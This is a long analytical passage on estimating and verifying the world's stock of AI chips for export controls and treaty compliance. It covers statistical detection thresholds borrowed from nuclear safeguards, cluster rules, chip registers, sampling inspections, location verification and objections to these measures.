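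The method works worse as plants get bigger. Cochran describes a small reprocessing plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, of which about 1% is plutonium. Unexplained differences at such plants are typically 0.5–1% of the plutonium processed, or 4–8 kilograms a year, which is half to one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times as large. Cochran concludes that a country with one of them could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection.

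As the world buys more chips, the error in the total count grows, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous project does not. According to Scher and colleagues, the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the stock.

Experts still disagree about the significant quantities for nuclear material. Cochran argues that those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large, which would require measurements eight times as precise. The IAEA accepted the 1977 figures as planning guidelines, not requirements. It has kept them but no longer applies them everywhere, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent quantity for chips.

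Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because an inspector with access to a data centre can count them one by one. A reprocessing plant holds its plutonium in liquids and powders, which operators have to measure.

SemiAnalysis already makes something like a material balance for GPUs. Nanos and colleagues report that the supply chain has consistently shipped significantly more GPUs than data centres outside China have reported installing. The firm calls the gap "GPUs Without Borders" and treats it as evidence of smuggling, but some of it is probably chips awaiting installation. Assuming a one-quarter delay, roughly 4 million H100e were still waiting to be installed at the end of 2025, more than twice the 1.0–1.8 million implied by the firm's figure for restricted chips in China. A balance for chips therefore needs a line for those in transit and in storage, just as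 a nuclear plant's balance includes the material still in its pipes.

### The 3.29 test

The nuclear goals of 95% detection and 5% false alarms lead to a simple test for any count. An inspector independently estimates how many chips exist and subtracts the number owners have declared. The standard error of that difference is σ, and the smallest hidden amount the inspector has to detect is Q, the quantity of concern.

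If nobody is hiding anything, the difference should be zero on average. Assuming the errors follow a normal distribution, it will exceed 1.645 standard deviations only 5% of the time, so the inspector raises an alarm at that threshold.

If someone is hiding Q chips, the difference averages Q. It will exceed the alarm level 95% of the time only if Q is another 1.645σ above that level. So

Q ≥ 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ,

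or

σ ≤ Q ÷ 3.29.

For a quantity of concern of 100,000 H100e, the standard error can be at most about 30,400, or 0.15% of a stock of 20 million. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, so an easier way to remember the test is that the interval may extend at most half the quantity of concern either way. Here that is ±50,000, or ±0.25% of the stock.

Present estimates fall far short of this. An interval of ±20% on 20 million H100e extends 4 million either way, so the smallest hidden amount an inspector could reliably detect is about 8 million. That is more than any single company owned at the end of 2025. If the makers' errors are independent and the interval is only ±13%, the smallest detectable amount is still 5.2 million.

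The test is also lenient because it assumes that the estimator's errors average out to zero. A consistent bias can do more harm. Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon was about 0.7 million H100e too high. An inspector comparing that estimate with an honest declaration would have accused Amazon of hiding seven times the quantity of concern.

A false-alarm rate of 5% may also be too high for a treaty. If inspectors checked 100 honest countries every quarter, they would make about 20 false accusations a year. Reducing the rate to 0.1% raises the alarm threshold to 3.09σ, and the standard error can then be at most Q ÷ 4.74, or about 21,100 H100e if the quantity of concern (Q) is 100,000 H100e.

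### National quotas

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, capped chip exports by country. It put the United States and 18 close allies in a top tier, and China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes in a bottom tier. Each country in between got a quota of 790 million TPP, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. That equals about 49,900 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the cap as 50,000 advanced GPUs and says a country could double it by signing an agreement with the United States.

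The caps never came into use. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed most of it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The caps are still a good example because other quotas would raise the same questions.

An agency can run a quota like this by adding up the exports it licenses, but it needs an outside estimate to find chips that arrive without a licence. If it wants to catch any country that exceeds a quota of 50,000 H100e by a fifth, the quantity of concern is 10,000, so the standard error can be at most about 3,040 and the 90% interval at most ±10% of the quota.

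Trade data are far less accurate than that. If the gap between Chinese and Malaysian records consisted entirely of AI servers, that gap alone would be 83,000–222,000 H100e, or 1.7 to 4.5 times a country's entire quota.

The quota also excluded chips bought by validated end users, which were companies that the US government had approved in advance. An estimator would therefore have had to subtract those companies' chips from the national total to find how many counted toward the quota.

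The quota's unit also affects the result. Because the quota was in TPP, a country could have used it up with 49,900 H100s or with only 13,200 GB300s. By 8-bit speed, those GB300s count as 33,000 H100e, two-thirds of what a country buying only H100s could have bought.

### Clusters and their users

The US rule of 19 November 2026 depends on who uses the chips. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing time was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so a Chinese company could legally rent chips it could not buy. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions.

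Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals about 758 H100s. It also equals 200 GB300s, which fit in three racks.

Even a perfect world total would be of no use here, since 758 H100e is about 0.004% of 20 million. The regulator has to know three things about each cluster:

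- **Size.** The threshold applies to the combined computing power of a data centre's covered customers. According to Morrison Foerster, it also applies across "linked data centers", which share work as if they were one. Two sites of 500 H100e each could therefore be under the threshold separately and over it together.
- **Place.** The rule applies worldwide, but the regulator still has to know which sites are linked and where to send an inspector.
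- **User.** The customer's own address isn't enough, because the rule follows the headquarters of its ultimate parent.

Restrictions on buying chips also depend on where the parent company is headquartered. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports May 2026 guidance that the licence requirement covers a Chinese company's subsidiaries wherever they operate.

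Satellite images are little help at this size. At Stargate Abilene's ratio of 864 H100e per megawatt, 758 H100e need less than one megawatt, about as much as a small office complex. The rule instead relies on what exporters know about their customers.

A low threshold makes large-scale evasion cumbersome. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100e abroad. Splitting that capacity into pieces below the threshold would take about 1,350 data centres with no links between them.

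### A treaty limit or halt

Scher and colleagues set much lower limits. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. For models that already exist, it would ban further training above 10^23. It would also require any cluster larger than 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility.

Other rules also use training compute, though with higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its developer then has extra duties. Developers can calculate this figure from their own records. An outsider can only work out how many chips a secret run would need:

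operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds.

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If 100,000 of them run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, the total is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million = 3 × 10^26 operations.

The same chips at the same utilisation would do 6 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic. Any comparison with a legal threshold should therefore state the number format. The draft treaty uses the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the actual number of operations.

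The same formula can turn a training limit into a quantity of concern. The next table assumes a 90-day run in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation and a world stock of 20 million H100e.

| Secret training run to detect | H100s it needs | Largest standard error | As a share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 operations | 100,000 | 30,400 | 0.15% |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 9,800 | 0.05% |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 980 | 0.005% |
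| 10^24 | 320 | 98 | 0.0005% |

No method based on sales, prices or electricity could come close to the accuracy required in the last row. A treaty with a limit of 10^24 operations needs a list of clusters, which inspectors can check one by one. A world total is still useful for checking whether the list leaves out a great many chips.

Speed matters as well as accuracy. In the nuclear case, the IAEA estimates that a country with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7–10 days, but it aims to detect a diversion within a month. Cochran criticises this gap and adds that even detection within 7–10 days would leave too little time for diplomacy.

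In MIRI's draft, the deadline for registering all clusters of a given size more closely matches the time a cluster of that size would take to reach 10^24 operations. The table compares the two, with computing times that assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline for registration | How hard it is to find, according to the draft |
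|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Challenging |

The largest clusters are the exception, because one with 100,000 H100e could finish a forbidden run on the first day, so inspectors would have to know about it before the treaty began. The limit of 16 H100e is also a compromise. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce, while a cluster of 16 would take two years to complete a forbidden run.

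The draft defines an H100e by 16-bit speed or TPP, and separately limits a cluster's memory to that of 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). For example, a cluster could contain 106 H20s under the TPP limit, but only 13 under the memory limit. An inspector therefore couldn't apply the memory limit using Epoch AI's figures in H100e.

### Falling compute needs

A fixed quantity of concern may soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year as developers find better methods. If that continues while the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the allowable error in a count, as a share of the stock, shrinks by a factor of 7.5 each year.

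| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e needed for the same ability | 100,000 | 33,000 | 11,000 |
| World stock (H100e) | 20 million | 50 million | 125 million |
| Largest standard error | 0.15% | 0.02% | 0.003% |

Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same research, a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A treaty body might get no warning of another such jump. This is partly why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips, and the draft treaty lets its technical body lower the limits.

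However, this objection applies only to rules about a fixed level of ability. Some governments may worry more about a rival catching up with the leading developers, who are using more chips each year. OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. A secret project with a tenth of that capacity would need 170,000 H100e, or about 500,000 if OpenAI's capacity tripled. The quantity of concern can therefore grow with the stock under a rule about the balance between rivals, but not under a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence altogether.

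### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also try to evade a cluster limit by dividing the work among several sites. Sixty-three sites with 16 H100s each would have 1,008 chips. Together they could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days, if the connections between the sites caused no delay.

Connections do cause delay, and the draft's definition of a cluster is meant to make use of that. It counts chips as one cluster if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second. Suppose several sites, each with 16 H100s, train copies of a model with 20 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so each site would need around 8 seconds to process a million tokens. Sending the resulting changes to the other sites, at 16 bits per parameter, would take 13 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, so the chips would be idle most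 of the time.

But the sites could exchange changes after every 50 million tokens instead of every million, and would then spend only about 3% of the time waiting. The model might learn less from each token, because the copies would drift apart between exchanges. Even so, a limit on bandwidth seems more likely to make training less efficient than to prevent it.

The memory limit is probably a stronger obstacle. During training, chips have to store more than the parameters, and engineers often allow about 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate, 1,280 gigabytes is enough for a model of at most 80 billion parameters. A developer training a larger model would have to split it between sites, which would then have to exchange data constantly.

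Sites that train a model together would still break the draft treaty, which also counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together. But they would be hard to find, because each site looks like a legal one. Inspectors would have to notice that 1,008 chips, or 0.005% of the world's stock, were missing from the records. Detecting distributed training therefore requires counting chips rather than searching for large buildings.

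### Whether partial detection deters

The 95% goal may be stricter than a treaty needs. The IAEA's standard agreement also aims at "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection", and a government might give up a secret project if it faced even a 30% chance of discovery. The risk needed to deter a government depends on the penalty and on how badly it wants the project.

A count with an interval of ±20% doesn't give even a modest chance of detecting hidden chips unless the hidden stock is very large. With the alarm set to a 5% false alarm rate, the chances of detection are as follows.

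| Hidden H100e | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 100,000 | 5.4% |
| 1 million | 11% |
| 2 million | 21% |
| 4 million | 50% |
| 8 million | 95% |

A country that hid 100,000 H100e would be barely more likely to trigger an alarm than an honest one. Because innocent errors would trigger alarms nearly as often, an alarm would be almost no evidence that a country had hidden chips. Repeating the count every quarter would help little, because errors in price tend to persist from one count to the next.

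Deterrence is more plausible when several methods each have some chance of exposing a hidden cluster. If five methods each had a 20% chance, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 67%. Inspections and whistleblowers can also produce evidence that a statistical alarm can't, such as the address of an undeclared data centre.

The objection is therefore a good argument for a treaty with imperfect inspections, but not for relying on today's estimates of the total. The hidden cluster would also have to be found before its training run ended, and a 90-day run could end before chip makers had published their sales for the quarter in which it began.

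## Registers, reporting and inspections that would improve the count

If every AI chip were registered when it left the factory, nobody would have to estimate the number of chips from Nvidia's revenue. Most of the records needed for a register already exist. Makers give chips serial numbers, exporters file customs forms, and data-centre operators keep lists of their equipment. But different companies hold these records, and nobody combines them.

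BIS, the US export-control agency, has only some of the records it would need for a count. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that its licence applications and export filings add up to everything a customer has ever received. These records don't show what the customer still has, so they resemble a perpetual inventory that never subtracts retired chips. BIS gets better records from data-centre companies it has approved in advance, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

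### One chip, from packaging to scrap

In a full register, the maker would enter each chip's serial number and first buyer. Later owners would report sales, operators would report where they installed the chip, and whoever scrapped it would report that. The table traces an imaginary H200 that a Singaporean cloud company buys for a data centre in Malaysia.

| What happens | What the register needs | How the record can break |
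|---|---|---|
| TSMC packages the chip | Serial number, model, date | Someone sells a chip that the plant recorded as a failed unit |
| Nvidia sells it to a server maker | New owner | The server maker reports a total, not serial numbers |
| The server maker sells it inside a server | Buyer, and which chips are in which server | A reseller in between reports nothing |
| The server travels to Malaysia | Export and import declarations | The shipper labels it "computer components" |
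| The operator installs it | Site, rack, date | The chip sits in a warehouse for months |
| The cloud company rents it out | User and the user's parent company | The operator reports only the owner |
| Nvidia replaces it under warranty | Old and new serial numbers | The "broken" chip still works, and someone sells it |
| The last owner scraps it | Proof of destruction | The owner writes it off and sells it |

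Resale is probably the weakest point. Nvidia uses only a few large distributors, but they sell through many small resellers around the world, and Avellar and Grunewald don't think anyone could follow every chip's full paper trail. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the source of many later ideas about chip registers, proposes holding the last recorded holder responsible for any chip that goes missing before reaching its final owner. A server maker would then have a reason to report each sale, because it would remain responsible for any chip it sold without reporting.

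The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts broken and surplus chips as working until the treaty body arranges certification of their destruction, and it requires 14 days' notice of any transfer. With rules like these, estimators could use records of when chips were retired instead of assuming how long they stay in service. CNAS argues that BIS could use its existing powers to require notice of re-exports and changes of owner.

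A register also needs a check on the makers, which component records can provide. Suppose, using invented quantities, that packaging plants receive 8.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a quarter and register a million B300s, each with eight stacks. They document 200,000 ruined stacks and have 100,000 in storage. That leaves 100,000 stacks unexplained, enough for 12,500 chips. Unlike Epoch AI's component data, plant records would make this check independent of sales estimates. Chinese factories would also have to share their records, or the check would miss Huawei's chips.

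### Chips sold before the register began

A register that started in January 2027 would be missing the chips sold before then, a projected total of about 50 million H100e. If the capacity sold each year kept growing 2.5-fold, those older chips would make up 40% of all capacity ever sold by January 2028 and only 6% by January 2030.

However, the number of old chips would hardly fall in that time. An opening inventory that covered 99% of 50 million H100e would miss 500,000, five times the previous section's example of a quantity of concern. That could be too many for a strict treaty.

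The obvious way to build a chip register is to match two lists. Makers supply the serial numbers of all the chips they have shipped, and owners declare all the chips they hold. If makers list 1,000 chips, owners declare 930 and scrapping records cover another 40, inspectors have 30 left to look for. Some of those will have been smuggled, and others will be unaccounted for because paperwork was lost. An amnesty would probably help, since an owner who bought chips through a doubtful reseller won't declare them if that means losing them.

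Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are fairly optimistic about this step. They cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners, and suggest that more work would leave only about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

This bound is much less certain than it looks. The figures match Epoch AI's ownership totals in H100e, so they are probably not chip counts. More importantly, Epoch AI assigned many of the chips to owners by dividing up Nvidia's revenue. "Traced" here means that the chips are attributed to Microsoft or Meta in an estimate. Nobody has matched serial numbers, so a hidden cluster could include chips that were attributed to a well-known company.

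A register has to deal with chips made before it began only once. If every new chip gets an entry, the number of unregistered chips can't grow, and it falls as those chips fail.

### Checking 300 chips

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip to test a site's declaration. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, a chip chosen at random has a 99% chance of being there. The chance that n such chips are all there is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. In general,

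checks needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − share missing),

or roughly three divided by the share missing.

| Share of declared chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of a site makes little difference to how many chips inspectors need to check. If 1% of the chips are missing, a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip takes 294 random checks at a site with 10,000 chips and 258 at a site with 1,000. If 100,000 of 20 million registered chips had disappeared, about 600 random checks around the world would probably reveal that some were missing. Estimates from sales and prices could not detect such a loss.

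A single missing chip does not prove cheating, though. If an honest operator has clerical errors in 0.5% of its records, 300 checks will find at least one gap 78% of the time. Inspectors should respond to a gap by asking for the repair record or checking more chips.

A cheat can also fill the empty slot with a replica. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors allege that the defendants repackaged non-working replica servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. If inspectors recognise a replica only half the time, they need about 600 checks instead of 300. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works. In the strongest version of this test, a chip proves its identity cryptographically. Inspectors should also choose the serial numbers after the operator has submitted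 its list, and visit an owner's nearby sites on the same day so that nobody can move chips between them.

A cheaper option is for BIS to pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24–48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centres already swap out faulty GPUs, as the Delta supercomputer's records show. Owners of Blackwell racks would probably have to send a whole tray of four GPUs.

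None of these measures would find a site that nobody has declared. A company could declare 10,000 chips, keep them all in place and run another 10,000 in a warehouse across town. Inspectors could check all the declared chips and find nothing wrong.

Inspectors should draw their sample from the chip makers' ledger instead of the operator's list. Someone would then have to produce each selected chip, even if it was sitting in a warehouse and missing from the operator's list. Only chips that were never entered in the ledger could not be selected.

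To estimate how many chips were never registered, inspectors could find a sample of chips in some other way, such as through tips, and look them up in the register. If 950 out of 1,000 had entries, the register would be about 95% complete. Statistical offices use a second survey to check a census in much the same way. The estimate is reliable only if the sampled chips are about as likely to be registered as chips in general. Chips seized from smugglers would make the register look less complete than it is, and chips in famous data centres would make it look more complete.

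Koopmanschap and Barten judge that physical searches work for undeclared sites of about 10,000 H100e or more. A site with 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Their main evidence is a single satellite-image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. The test didn't include sites that someone had tried to hide.

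### What a chip can report about its location

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives after one millisecond must come from within about 100 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow the area further.

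Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but not to identify a building or always to distinguish Singapore from the data centres just across the water in Johor.

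A successful location check shows that a particular chip was running in a certain area at a certain time. It doesn't show who was using the chip, and it can't cover chips in transit or storage, such as the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Location checks therefore give a minimum for the number of running chips, and the register still has to cover the rest.

It is also hard to tell whether a chip that stops responding has been smuggled or has simply failed. At the Delta supercomputer's replacement rates, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would lose 360–820 a year to ordinary faults.

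A cheater could make a chip seem closer to the server than it is by routing its reply through unusually fast network connections, or could take over the server. Copying the chip's key would be worse, because a computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) say it is unclear whether current chips are secure enough to prevent this copying.

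Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that "neoclouds" outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips for BIS audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026), while Nvidia had sold about seven million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Even so, a published total from this software would be useful, because neoclouds are the owners that estimators know least about.

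### The law in December 2026

The United States briefly had a reporting rule for large clusters. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, or 50,000–100,000 H100s depending on the number format. BIS proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Few clusters were big enough to qualify at the time, so the reports would have covered only the largest sites and left out most of the stock.

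The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported advanced chips. As drafted, it allows verification through inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress was still considering new limits on chip sales on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). A separate Senate bill from April 2025 would reward people who report export violations.

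Even if it passes, the Chip Security Act would improve the count mainly outside the United States, which has most of the world's capacity.

The European Union has the broadest reporting duty, but it doesn't require data centres to report how many AI chips they have. Under rules from 2024, all data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, except defence sites, must report their power, energy and water use every year. A site with only about 340 H100s would reach that threshold.

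Official statistics don't count AI chips separately either. The proposed US electricity survey would measure data centres' power use, not their chips. The 2025 System of National Accounts classifies AI as a type of software and groups AI chips with other computer hardware.

### What the main proposals assume about the count

Shavit proposed a way to catch forbidden training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, and inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips. The sample is only useful if it comes from a complete list, so the plan includes a "chip-owner directory" that tracks chips from the factory onward.

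Shavit calculated that detecting a training run of 10^25 operations within a month, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 checks a year if the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. At 1,000 checks per inspector a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. More inspectors would be needed if the world had more computing capacity or if the limit on training runs were lower. With 50 million H100e, the same limit would require about 390 inspectors, and the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations would require about 3,900.

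The plan in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) needs a less detailed count because it covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months. Owners would declare their large clusters, inspectors would check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and small owners might be exempt. The plan's "six layers" are security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can reveal undeclared clusters, which a register is worst at detecting. Finding these clusters matters because even excellent monitoring of declared chips is of little use if hiding chips is easy.

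Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume a harder case, in which developers can split training among many small data centres with little loss, so verification has to reach those sites as well. Even so, they think countries could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expresses more doubt about rules that someone could break with few chips, because inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster.

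Almost every plan includes a register. Koopmanschap and Barten find a chip location registry in seven of the eight proposals they compare. They don't count the eighth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), but it also describes a central database of owners, transfers and locations.

| Proposal | What the count has to include |
|---|---|
| Shavit | Nearly all new data-centre chips, by serial number |
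| Baker and colleagues | Clusters, or scattered collections, of thousands of chips |
| Harack and colleagues | Small data centres as well as large ones |
| Scher and colleagues | Every cluster larger than 16 H100e |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Chips under US export controls |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | All new AI chips, plus a search for old ones when the agreement starts |

### Objections

Location checks are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for a network of servers. Site visits cost more. If the roughly 40 million H100e now running were all in 100-megawatt sites, there would be about 460 sites, and checking 300 chips a year at each would take about 140 inspectors at Shavit's rate. Many real sites are smaller, so more inspectors would be needed. BIS had a total budget of $191 million in 2025 and many other duties,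 so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using accredited private auditors.

Companies also regard the number of chips they own as a trade secret. Baker and colleagues argue that ownership is much less sensitive than use, since declarations of use would involve models and code. The operator of a register could also keep individual entries confidential and publish only totals by country. Statistical offices already handle business surveys this way, and the US government doesn't publish individual export filings.

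Sovereignty is the harder objection. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote-shutdown features in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. Huawei and its customers would be unlikely to declare their chips to a register run by Washington, so the register could miss most of the Chinese-made chips, which total about 900,000 H100e. An international body would have a better chance, though Washington and Beijing would both have to trust it. Russia and the United States accepted inspections of their missiles under the START treaties. For chips, Shavit suggests taking a sample to a neutral site so that inspectors needn't enter a data centre.

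A list of every large cluster would also show attackers what to target, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, has called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, but they never put that in writing. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill forbids features that would weaken a chip's cybersecurity. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the option of on-site audits would suit data centres that stay offline for security.

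The doubts about chip security are well founded. Baker and colleagues list several cases in which researchers with small budgets defeated the hardware security of leading companies. Some flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Until chips are harder to tamper with, location reports are better used to choose which sites to inspect than to replace inspections.
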